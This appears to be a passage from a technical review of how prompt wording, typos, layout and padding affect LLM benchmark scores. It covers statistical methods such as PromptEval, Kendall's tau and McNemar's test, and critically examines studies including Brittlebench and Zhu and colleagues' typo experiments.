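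*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a more detailed split that also separates the overall effect of a version from its interaction with particular items. In the worked table, the column averages have a variance of 0.078, exactly half of V_prompt. This half reflects versions that are easier or harder overall, such as padding, and a developer could reduce it by avoiding the harmful version. The other half arises because the same change affects items differently, so no single choice of version removes it. Any such split makes sense only if the variants measure the same thing, so the paper requires them to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the reasoning level and the scoring method.

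### Estimating the scores of many prompts from a few runs

Testing many versions of a prompt takes a lot of computation. The knowledge benchmark MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so trying 100 prompt templates on all of them takes about 1.4 million runs for each model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, a method that fills in a small part of the table and estimates the rest.

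1. Choose which cells to run. The program repeatedly picks a template with the fewest runs so far and pairs it with one of the least-used questions, which spreads the runs evenly.
2. Fit a formula to the results. In the simplest version, the probability of a pass is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)), where θ is the strength of the template and β is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%, and if θ is higher by 2, it is 88%. This is the Rasch model, which researchers also use in educational testing.
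3. Estimate each template's score by combining its actual results with the predicted probabilities for the questions it has not tried.
4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the quantiles. The 5% quantile, for example, is a score that only about 5% of the templates fall to or below.

Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what an inexperienced user might get. The 5% quantile is a less extreme version of the worst-variant score, because it does not depend on a single template with an unusually low score.

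When checked against complete tables of results, the method estimated the quantiles accurately with about as many runs as it takes to test two to four templates in full. In most cases, 200 runs were enough to estimate the median. The extremes needed more, so the method saves fewer runs for anyone interested mainly in worst-case performance.

The simple formula also gives each template a single strength across all questions, so it cannot represent a template that helps with some questions and hurts with others. It can estimate how template scores are distributed, but it is poor at identifying which questions flip.

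### Comparing rankings

A perturbation may lower every model's score without changing which model scores highest. To check this, researchers rank the models on each version of the prompts and calculate how well the rankings agree.

Kendall's τ compares the models two at a time. If P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and Q is the number in opposite order, then, without ties, τ = (P − Q)/(P + Q). It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. If only the last two of four models swap places, five of the six pairs stay in the same order, so τ is (5 − 1)/(5 + 1), or about 0.67.

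Spearman's correlation uses the change in each model's rank, d, and the number of models, n. Without ties, it is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(n(n² − 1)), which gives 0.80 for the same swap. Kendall's W measures agreement among any number of rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. It is based on the spread of the models' total ranks, which is widest when every ranking puts the models in the same order.

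Mizrahi and colleagues found W between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen harder ones. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another. Some of these changes in rank must be due to chance, because they tested each instruction on about 100 samples. A model that passes half of them has a standard error of five percentage points, so closely matched models will often swap ranks by chance. Still, the differences between instructions were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks.

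About 10% of the paraphrases for the simple tasks and 16% for the harder ones were incorrect, but removing them left the model rankings by maximum, average and combined score almost unchanged, with τ averaging at least 0.95. Every model gets the same faulty prompts, so they distort comparisons between models less than they distort the measured drop in each model's performance.

More recent results are less alarming. Faghih and colleagues found that a model's average score over paraphrases stayed close to its score on the original wording, so the original score was still a good guide to which models were better overall. The models are newer, but the test design probably matters too. Mizrahi and colleagues changed the instruction shared by every item in a task, so one bad wording could hurt a model on all of them. Faghih and colleagues reworded each question separately, and the helpful and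 harmful wordings largely cancelled out.

Averaging over topics also hides how much the template affects scores. Maia Polo and colleagues found only small differences between templates when they averaged over all 57 MMLU subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates were typically about ten points apart.

Counting how often a ranking changes is a cruder measure than calculating a correlation. For example, the 63% that Romanou and colleagues report counts any change in the order of six models, even a swap between two adjacent models, which would still leave Spearman's correlation at 0.94.

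### Telling a real drop from chance

Because the clean and perturbed prompts are versions of the same items, a tester can use a paired test, which looks at the change on each item instead of comparing two averages. McNemar's test is the usual choice for pass/fail results. It ignores items whose result stays the same. If the perturbation has no overall effect, each remaining item is as likely to have changed from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

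In the earlier example, a model loses 8 items and gains 6 out of 100. Fourteen coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven 79% of the time, so the two-point drop is no evidence of a real effect. If the model had lost 12 and gained 2, the probability would be about 1.3%, and chance would be a poor explanation. The test detects only a net change, so it would not detect Tran's fifty changed answers if gains and losses were equal.

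Pairing also makes smaller differences detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that each pass about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If their averages are treated as coming from separate tests, the difference must be at least 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing the results by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging several attempts at each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise recommends analysing differences question by question.

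Adding paraphrases does not add independent items. If a model's results never depended on wording, ten versions of 100 questions would contain no more information than the 100 originals. Treating them as 1,000 separate questions would then make the standard error about three times too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by resampling. A program draws questions at random, keeps all the paraphrases of each one together, recalculates the score and repeats this many times. The spread of these scores gives the uncertainty.

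Reporting only the largest of several measured drops tends to overstate the effect of the perturbations, because every measurement contains some error and the largest drop is likely to be one that error increased. Suppose ten perturbations have no effect at all and each measured drop has an independent error with a standard deviation of two points. The average drop will be about zero, but the largest will be about three points on average. With three perturbations, it would be about 1.7 points. For the same reason, the worst-variant score and the spread tend to make a model look less robust than it is, and this bias grows with the number of variants.

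Brittlebench reports the largest drop in each group of perturbations, but the word-level group has six changes and the padding group has only three. Chance therefore inflates the word-level figure more, though probably only slightly, because each drop is an average over six benchmarks. Reporting only the largest drop can also hide improvements. All three kinds of paraphrase raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by between 1.8 and 3.2 points, but Brittlebench reports its largest drop from paraphrasing as 0.00.

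The same bias affects the search for a *best* prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated the maximum for OpenAI's models by narrowing the instructions to ten and taking the highest score. They chose the best one and scored it on the same samples, so the estimate is probably a little too high. They recommend that developers choosing a prompt check the chosen prompt on new samples. A tester can do the same with the worst variant by using half of the items to find it and the other half to measure the drop.

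## Typos and other character errors

Published results on typos conflict. In one 2026 test, swapping two letters in a tenth of the words lowered four small models' scores on school maths problems by an average of 24 points. In another, which included two of the same models, swapped letters lowered scores by about two points. Part of the gap probably comes from how the testers treated numbers. The first team allowed typos in numbers, so a model could correctly solve the problem it received and still be marked wrong.

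### How a typo splits a word

Before a language model reads a prompt, a program called a tokenizer divides the text into tokens. With the word "doctor", this works as follows:

1. The tokenizer has a fixed list of tokens, which includes many common words. "Doctor" is on the list, so it becomes one token.
2. The misspelling "doctro" is not on the list, so the tokenizer builds it from shorter entries. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect models, one tokenizer produces "doc" and "tro".
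3. The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Much of what it learned in training about doctors is tied to the token "doctor", which is no longer there.
4. Each token then draws information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. The model has to use this to work out from the pieces and the surrounding words that the writer meant "doctor".

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) point out in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that one wrong character can change the tokens more than a missing word does. Deleting a word leaves the surrounding tokens unchanged, while a typo makes the tokenizer split the word differently. *TokSuite* reports that typos tend to cause more problems with tokenizers that keep most words whole, because tokenizers that use smaller pieces split the correct and misspelled forms in more similar ways.

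A typo changes both a word's spelling and how it is split into tokens. Researchers can study the effect of the split alone by giving a model correctly spelled text split in unusual ways. For example, "probable" can also be split into "prob" and "able", as Jain, Day and Can note in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026). Models cope with this fairly well. When text was split at random in *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo-2 kept 73.1%.

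Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, made every character a separate token. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school maths problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 69.6%.

### Accuracy with typos and filler words

Zhu and colleagues ran the most detailed recent study of typos. They tested four small open-weight models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work) and HellaSwag (which continuation of a text is most plausible). They made three kinds of change: hitting a neighbouring key ("expkains"), swapping two neighbouring letters ("meltde") and adding fillers such as "um" or "you know". Each test used 1,000 items and three random seeds. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K at the 10%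 setting.

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

Both kinds of typo lowered accuracy substantially, while fillers made almost no difference. Accuracy fell further as the number of typos grew. When typos affected 30% of the words, average accuracy over all four benchmarks fell from 74% to below 40%, and on PIQA the models did no better than guessing.

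A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, was less affected. On 100 GSM8K problems, its accuracy fell 13 points when letters were swapped but only one point when letters were replaced with those on neighbouring keys. On Chinese maths problems, "keyboard" errors lowered its accuracy from 94% to 64%. However, the program made these errors by replacing a character with one that has a nearby number in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, and people typing Chinese do not make that mistake.

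The losses on GSM8K are larger than I would expect from splitting words into more tokens alone. Llama-3.1-8B lost 13 points when every character of every word became a separate token, but 28 points when one word in ten had swapped letters. The two teams' scores on clean prompts differ, so their set-ups were not identical, but something other than splitting probably caused much of the 28-point loss.

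### Typos that change numbers

Swapping two letters usually leaves a word readable, but swapping two different digits changes the number. Suppose a test problem is to find the total number of rolls a baker sells, given 48 in the morning and 20 in the afternoon. If a typo turns 48 into 84, a model that answers 104 has solved the problem it received, but its answer is marked wrong because the answer key still has 68.

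An edit that changes a needed number changes the correct answer, so it does not preserve the prompt's meaning. Zhu and colleagues describe their edits as meaning-preserving, but they mention no protection for digits in their method description or appendices, and in one analysis they count the cases where a typo changed a numeral. They also acknowledge that a corrupted numeral is still a valid numeral, so nothing in the prompt reveals the error.

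The analysis covered 237 answers that the four models had got right on clean GSM8K problems. With swapped letters, 77% of the answers became wrong if a typo hit a numeral, compared with 33% if none did. Whether a typo hit a numeral was the only significant predictor of failure among the three tested. The other two were the share of damaged tokens and the amount of attention those tokens received.

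Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that models fail when a typo damages information they cannot recover from the rest of the prompt. That is true, but a careful person could not recover the 48 either. The 77% therefore mostly measures how often changing a problem changes its answer, and is weak evidence of whether the model copes with bad spelling.

Changed numbers could account for a large drop in accuracy even if they are a small part of the text. If a problem contains three numbers of two or more digits, and each has a 10% chance of a typo, about 27% of such problems will have a typo in a number. A model that solved every problem correctly as written would still be marked wrong on most of those.

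The pattern of losses also points to numbers. The next table averages the drops of the four small models at the 10% setting.

| Benchmark | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 9 points | 7 points |
| PIQA | 16 points | 16 points |
| HellaSwag | 14 points | 15 points |
| GSM8K | 13 points | 24 points |

Swapped letters did much more harm than neighbouring-key typos only on GSM8K, where nearly every answer depends on exact numbers. Stronger models show the same contrast. GPT-4o's score on GSM8K fell 18 points with swapped letters and 4 points with neighbouring-key typos. On PIQA, its score did not fall with swapped letters but fell 14 points with neighbouring-key typos.

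Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, excluded numerals from their typos so that the answer key would stay valid. Their five models, which included Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, lost an average of 4.2 points on GSM8K with neighbouring-key typos and 1.9 with swapped letters. When the researchers varied the number of typos, accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained a typo. In the earlier study, by contrast, Qwen3.5-9B lost 15 points with letters swapped in 5% of the words.

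The studies also differ in other ways; for instance, Hu and colleagues edited only the question and left the answer options and format instructions intact. Testing the explanation fairly would require running the same models on the same problems twice, once with digits protected and once without.

Typos in numerals cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy. A third of the answers changed from right to wrong even when no typo hit a numeral, and accuracy on PIQA, which rarely depends on arithmetic, still fell by 16 points. Some answers also change by chance. When Hu and colleagues ran the same clean prompts twice with greedy decoding, 7.5% of the results flipped because of small differences in how the computer batched and added up its calculations. But those flips go in both directions, so they cannot produce a large net drop.

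### Typos in instructions

Numbers have to be exact, but in a prompt with constraints, the word limit, a required keyword or the name of a format can matter just as much. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, tested the effect of three levels of typos on several benchmarks, including IFEval. They describe the heaviest level as a stress test rather than ordinary typing.

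At that level, GPT-5.2's score on IFEval fell from 78.4% to 52.9%. On AlpacaFarm, where an LLM judge compares the model's response with a reference response, its score fell only from 92.2% to 91.4%. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have understood most requests well enough to write a good response but missed many of the exact constraints. The other three models also lost more on IFEval than on AlpacaFarm, but the gap between the two drops was smaller.

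Some of those constraints may no longer have been in the prompt. In Liu and colleagues' study, two team members compared 45 prompts at each level with the originals, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 88.3% of the prompts at the lightest level kept both their meaning and their key information, compared with 76.7% at the middle level and 63.3% at the heaviest. If a typo garbles a keyword that the response must include, the checking program still looks for the original spelling, so a model that copies the garbled word fails.

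The judges may have been strict, since GPT-5.2 still solved 91.0% of GSM8K problems at the heaviest typo level, compared with 96.8% without typos. Most of the maths problems must therefore have remained solvable. Only five of the 45 prompts came from IFEval, too few to estimate how many of its constraints the typos had destroyed. The 25-point drop therefore includes both real failures and failures on an unknown number of requests that the typos had damaged.

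### Testing whether split words cause the errors

Zhu and colleagues argue that typos do harm by splitting words into rare tokens, which attract attention that should go to the rest of the prompt. They call this attention diversion and measure it as the share of attention that goes to damaged tokens. With swapped letters in 30% of the words, the share was 53% in Qwen3.5-9B but only 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's 17% is lower than the 30% of words with typos, so damaged tokens do not attract extra attention in every model.

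Typos split words into more tokens, which also makes the prompt longer, so the first causal test separated the effect of splitting from that of length. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 GSM8K problems in a clean version and four altered versions of about the same length as each other. Accuracy was 69.4% on the clean problems, 68.6% with fillers, 66.2% with neutral words added, 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos and 68.2% with swapped letters.

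Length clearly does little harm here. The evidence that splitting the text does harm is weaker. The two-point difference between neutral words and neighbouring-key typos could easily be chance with 500 problems. Swapped letters also did less harm than neutral words, although they split far more of the text. The researchers acknowledge the swapped-letter result and rely instead on a statistical analysis of 4,160 cases, in which more splitting went with more failures even after they controlled for length. But those cases came from prompts with typos in 5% to 30% of the words, so heavily split prompts also had more missing letters and, in maths, more wrong numbers.

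The length test also showed how much the results depend on the set-up. The table shows how many points Llama-3.1-8B lost on GSM8K in five of the team's experiments, all at the 10% setting.

| Experiment | Problems | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000, three seeds | 18.0 | 27.8 |
| Length comparison | 500 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Replacing damaged tokens | 100 | 38 | not tested |
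| Restoring attention and content | 100 | not tested | 34 |
| Spelling repair | 100 | 16 | 14 |

Chance might explain some of the spread among the smaller experiments, but not the difference between a drop of 28 points and one of 1.2. The prompts or the program that made the typos must have differed in some important way, so none of these figures reliably estimates how typos affect the model in general.

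#### Restoring attention and token content

A more ambitious test changed the model's internal calculations. The researchers ran each model on a clean problem and on the same problem with swapped letters. They then repeated the second run with parts of the first copied into it: the attention pattern, the embeddings of the original tokens (the "content"), or both. They measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

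recovery = (accuracy after copying − accuracy with typos) ÷ (clean accuracy − accuracy with typos)

A result of 100% means full recovery, and a negative result means that the change did further harm.

| Model | Points lost to typos | Attention restored | Content restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41% | +56% | +71% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25% | +25% | +54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59% | −27% | +45% |
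| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164% | +21% | −50% |

Restoring both gave clear gains in the first three models. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 24 of the 34 points it had lost. Restoring attention alone made performance worse, clearly so in every model except Mistral-7B, presumably because the model then attended to the right positions while they still held the wrong tokens. The Qwen results are very uncertain because the model had lost only 14 points, so a few answers can greatly change the percentage recovered.

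In another experiment, the researchers reduced the model's attention to unusual tokens, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by as much as 31 points. The model apparently needs these tokens to infer the intended meaning, so ignoring them is not a solution.

These results show that attention and content have to match. They do not show how much harm comes from split words, because restoring the content also restores the original numbers. If 48 had become 84, restoring the content would change it back to 48. Redirecting attention alone cannot correct the number, so it would fail whether the problem was a split word or a wrong number.

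#### Damage to needed and unneeded text

The clearest result came from GSM-IC, a dataset that adds an irrelevant sentence to GSM8K problems. Typos in the text needed for the answer lowered the score by 21.0 points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 28.0). Typos in an irrelevant passage of the same length lowered it by 2.5 points, which is within the range of chance.

The models therefore failed only when the damage reached text needed for the task, and not merely because split words drew some of their attention. In a maths problem, however, that text includes numbers, so this experiment too may partly measure the effect of changing the problem itself.

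#### Scanning errors

Errors from scanned documents are an exception to the simple version of the theory, in which errors that split more of the text lower accuracy more. Scanning software confuses characters that look alike, such as the letter O and zero. On Llama-3.3-70B, simulated scanning errors split more of the text than swapped letters did, but they lowered GSM8K accuracy only from 95% to 91%, while swapped letters lowered it to 79%. Doubling the rate of scanning errors split the text far more, yet accuracy was 93%.

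Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce pieces of text the model has often seen before. Another possible explanation is that a model can probably still read "1O" as ten, but has no reason to read "01" that way when the digits of "10" are swapped. With only 100 problems per condition, the differences among the scanning results mean little, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gap of 12 points or more between scanning errors and swapped letters.

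The study that protected numerals, by Hu and colleagues, gives better evidence that damaged words matter. Across 18 kinds of change, including edits that imitate speech, accuracy fell more when fewer of the original tokens survived (a correlation of 0.79). The number of new tokens had little relation to the drop. Missing letters also seem to matter. When typos changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by only 2.4. Typos were also more harmful when concentrated, with three typos in each of 20% of the words doing about twice as much harm as one typo in each of 50%.

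### Reasoning before answering

Zhu and colleagues found that neighbouring-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy more when it reasoned before answering, although reasoning might be expected to help a model notice and correct typos. With reasoning off, the typos lowered its average accuracy on the four benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5%, a drop of 9.3 points. With reasoning on, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 75.8%, a drop of 14.7 points. The researchers suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps.

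The evidence for this is thin. Each benchmark had only 100 items, and most of the difference comes from one of them.

| Benchmark | Drop with reasoning off | Drop with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11 points | 19 points |
| PIQA | 16 points | 8 points |
| HellaSwag | 6 points | 23 points |
| GSM8K | 4 points | 9 points |

Without HellaSwag, the average drops would be 10.3 and 12.0 points. Reasoning helped on PIQA. Changed numbers cannot explain the HellaSwag result, because its items rarely depend on calculation. Chance may explain part of it, and repeating the test with more items would show how much.

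Swapping letters lowered GPT-5.4's GSM8K score by 15 points with reasoning off and 23 with it on. Changed numbers are a plausible cause, since a model that works carefully through an altered problem will reach the altered answer. GPT-4o's score also fell more with reasoning. When it had to answer directly, it solved 42% of clean problems and 40% of those with swapped letters. When it wrote out its reasoning, it solved 90% and 70%. Reasoning greatly improved its results on both, but it also meant that more answers could go from right to wrong when a typo changed the problem.

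Reasoning seems to help when the typos leave numerals unchanged. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K problems with its reasoning mode off and on. Neighbouring-key typos lowered its score by 6.8 points without reasoning and 1.8 points with reasoning. Replacing letters at random lowered it by 7.3 points without reasoning and had no measurable effect with reasoning. This is one small model on one benchmark, but it shows that reasoning does not always make typos more harmful.

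### Repairing the spelling

If typos lower accuracy, correcting them before the model reads the prompt should restore it. Zhu and colleagues tried this in several ways. In the table, "warning" means telling the model that the text may contain errors, and "self-repair" means having the model rewrite the prompt before answering it. Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions in the first three rows. The figures show the change in accuracy, in points, compared with leaving the typos in.

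| Repair | BoolQ, neighbouring key | BoolQ, swapped letters | GSM8K, neighbouring key | GSM8K, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Warning | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Self-repair | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Rewriting by Llama-3.3-70B | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each condition had about 100 items, so the spell-checker raised or lowered the number of correct answers by a few. The larger rewriter restored all the lost accuracy in one condition and none in the other three.

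With neighbouring-key typos, self-repair reduced accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13%. The researchers say that the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. That cannot fully explain the drop, because a model that guesses yes or no should be right about half the time. The 13% accuracy suggests that most responses contained no usable answer, perhaps because the question was no longer clear in the rewritten prompt.

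The team also built a repair program that looked for rare words, improbable tokens and unusual splitting. It was fairly good at finding damaged words but restored the original in only 67–70% of cases, and its false-repair rate was 22–25%. The program did not clearly improve accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and clearly lowered accuracy in one. A wrong correction can be worse than a typo, because a fluent but wrong word gives the model no sign of an error.

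A spell-checker cannot repair a changed number, because 84 and 48 are both valid, so the failed repairs are weak evidence that models cannot benefit from spelling correction. Restoring the original tokens did bring back full accuracy, but that is the same as giving the model the clean prompt. A test with typos that leave numerals unchanged would show whether ordinary spell-checking helps when the original meaning can still be recovered from the text.

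Telling a model about errors in a prompt can help when the errors follow a regular pattern and none of the original text is lost. Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible character after every visible one, as a possible way to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. This lowered the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen3-30B in reasoning mode from 95.6% to 57.5%. Telling the model to remove the extra characters raised it to 72.8%. With three invisible characters after each visible one, accuracy fell to 2.2%, and the instruction raised it only to 3.0%.

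### Differences between models

A model's score on text without typos is a poor guide to how well it handles typos. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The task was to assign each of 500 short voice-assistant requests to one of 60 categories, such as setting an alarm or playing music. They concentrated on the 28 models that got more than 30% right without typos.

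| Change | Effect on accuracy across the 28 models |
|---|---|
| Typos | Drops from 1.3 to 25.9 points |
| Swapping neighbouring words | Average drop of 2.2 points, largest 6.4 |
| Removing punctuation | Almost no effect on average |
| Putting everything in lower case | Exactly 0.0 for every model |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest score on clean requests, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points when the requests contained typos. Its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 62.4% on clean requests and lost only 1.3 points, so it was about one point ahead with typos. Ganesh and colleagues generated the typos only once, so differences of a few points between models could change with another set of typos.

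The requests averaged about seven words, which may make typos more harmful than in a longer prompt, because the damaged word can be the one that identifies the category. The largest drop, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, may also be due to the researchers' limit of 20 output tokens, because that model was trained to reason before answering. A smaller model of the same kind scored zero on clean requests because it used up its 20 tokens before giving an answer. If typos made the larger model reason for longer, it would have run out of tokens more often.

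Ganesh and colleagues found no change in 28 different models when they converted requests to lower case, most likely because the requests were already in lower case. They do not report whether this was so. In the study by Hu and colleagues, removing both capitals and punctuation lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 2.2 points. This loss was small, but slightly larger than the loss from swapped letters.

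## Rewording, layout and padding

Some changes to a prompt's layout, padding or phrasing lower scores more than typos do. When Romanou and colleagues tested eight models, paraphrasing the questions lowered the scores of seven by about a point or less. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered the scores of three of the eight by more than ten points.

### Early evidence on layout

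Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied choices that most people make without thinking, such as whether a colon or a line break follows a label. They wrote a grammar, which is a set of rules that generates every allowed layout. In simplified form:

field = f(d) + s + text

layout = field 1 + c + field 2 + c + ...

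Here d is a label such as "Passage", f sets its capitalization, s separates the label from the text, and c joins one field to the next. In the prompt "Passage: ... || Answer: ...", s is a colon and a space, and c is two vertical bars. Writing "PASSAGE" or replacing the bars with a line break gives an equivalent layout. For lists of answer options, the grammar can also switch between markers such as (A) and [A]. The wording of the labels stays the same, and extra rules exclude combinations that people would be unlikely to write.

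Testing every layout on every item would cost too much, so the researchers built FormatSpread, a program that looks for the best and worst layouts within a fixed budget:

1. Draw a random set of equivalent layouts.
2. For each layout, keep a probability distribution for its true accuracy, based on its passes and failures so far.
3. Draw one random value from each distribution and run the layout with the highest value on a small batch of new items.
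4. Update that layout's distribution and repeat until half the budget is gone.
5. Spend the other half in the same way on the lowest values, to find the worst layout.

A layout with few results has a wide distribution, so the program sometimes draws a high value for it and tests it again. It rarely does this for a layout that has clearly done badly. The program therefore runs most of its tests on the layouts that might be the best or the worst.

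Sclar and colleagues tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten random layouts per task and one or five worked examples in each prompt. Across several Llama 2 and Falcon models, the median spread between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points. The largest reported spread was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Using larger models or more worked examples did not remove the effect. The researchers scored whichever answer option the model gave the highest probability, so badly formatted responses cannot explain the main results.

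Layout also affected comparisons between models, and a layout that suited one model often did not suit another. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B led the other by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the trailing model would lead by at least two points in another layout. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

A search like this needs enough items to be reliable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) ranked prompts for three small models using different random samples of 50 GSM8K problems. Rankings from different samples had an average correlation of only 0.46 to 0.76, depending on the model, and the top prompt often changed even when the overall rankings were similar.

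### Results from Brittlebench

All the models in the 2023 study are now obsolete. The October 2026 version of Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, covers newer ones, although none later than Claude Opus 4.5. It uses eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA), and the other two are GSM8K and the programming benchmark HumanEval. The perturbations fall into four groups:

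- **Word-level:** typos, deleted common words, split words, merged words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of one to ten spaces at random places.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Added context:** a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrase:** GPT-4o's three kinds of rewrite.

The next table shows the results for the six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points. The prompts contained no worked examples, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

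| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
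| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Each figure in the four middle columns is the drop from the *worst* change in its group. The last column averages those four drops, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. Averaging the drops from all 15 changes gives 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.1 for GPT-5 and 4.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 and Llama are close on this average, whereas the last column makes Llama look more than twice as sensitive. Llama has a few very large losses, and paraphrasing improves its score, which the table does not show.

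Word-level changes lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, and model size made little difference. Typos hurt most models more than any other change, but Claude Opus 4.5 lost more points to random runs of spaces (6.5) than to typos (4.3).

The models differed much more in how they handled padding. Quotation marks caused most of the losses, while spaces and line breaks were often harmless. Qwen3 8B lost 16.5 points with quotation marks, 1.6 with line breaks and nothing with spaces. Claude Opus 4.5 scored at least a point higher with spaces or line breaks than without them. A program that assembles prompts from pieces of text could easily add stray quotation marks, though few people would type five in a row.

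Some of the largest losses probably come from missing answers. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 33.1% to 10.7%. A model that misread the questions would still score well above that by guessing, so many responses probably contained no answer that the scoring program could extract.

#### GPT-5's unusual losses

Only GPT-5 lost much from paraphrasing, and its results have an odd pattern. Nine of the 12 changes other than padding lowered its score by 3.5 to 5 points, including changes as different as adding a persona, merging words and putting spaces around punctuation. Adding those spaces lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points and no other model's by more than 1.1. The three kinds of padding changed GPT-5's score by less than a point.

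It would be surprising if so many unrelated edits did equal harm. Some difference in how the researchers ran the tests could have lowered all nine scores, and repeated runs of the clean prompts would help to check this. The 5.7-point drop for paraphrases is also very uncertain. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, its 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

GPT-5 was much steadier in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested it on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no extra prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained format. Its accuracy was between 98.6% and 98.8% in all three conditions. Claude Opus 4 was just as stable, at 97.8% to 98.0%. Both models answered nearly all the questions correctly, which leaves less room for a change in the prompt to affect accuracy.

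#### Code and maths problems

The two benchmarks with open answers showed the largest drops, but these are hard to interpret. Word-level changes lowered Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damaged words into their programs, writing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run.

A HumanEval prompt contains the beginning of a program, which the model has to continue. Splitting a variable's name breaks the code, whereas an ordinary sentence is still clear when one of its words is split. A model that continues the damaged code faithfully will fail, so this test partly measures whether the model repairs the prompt without being asked.

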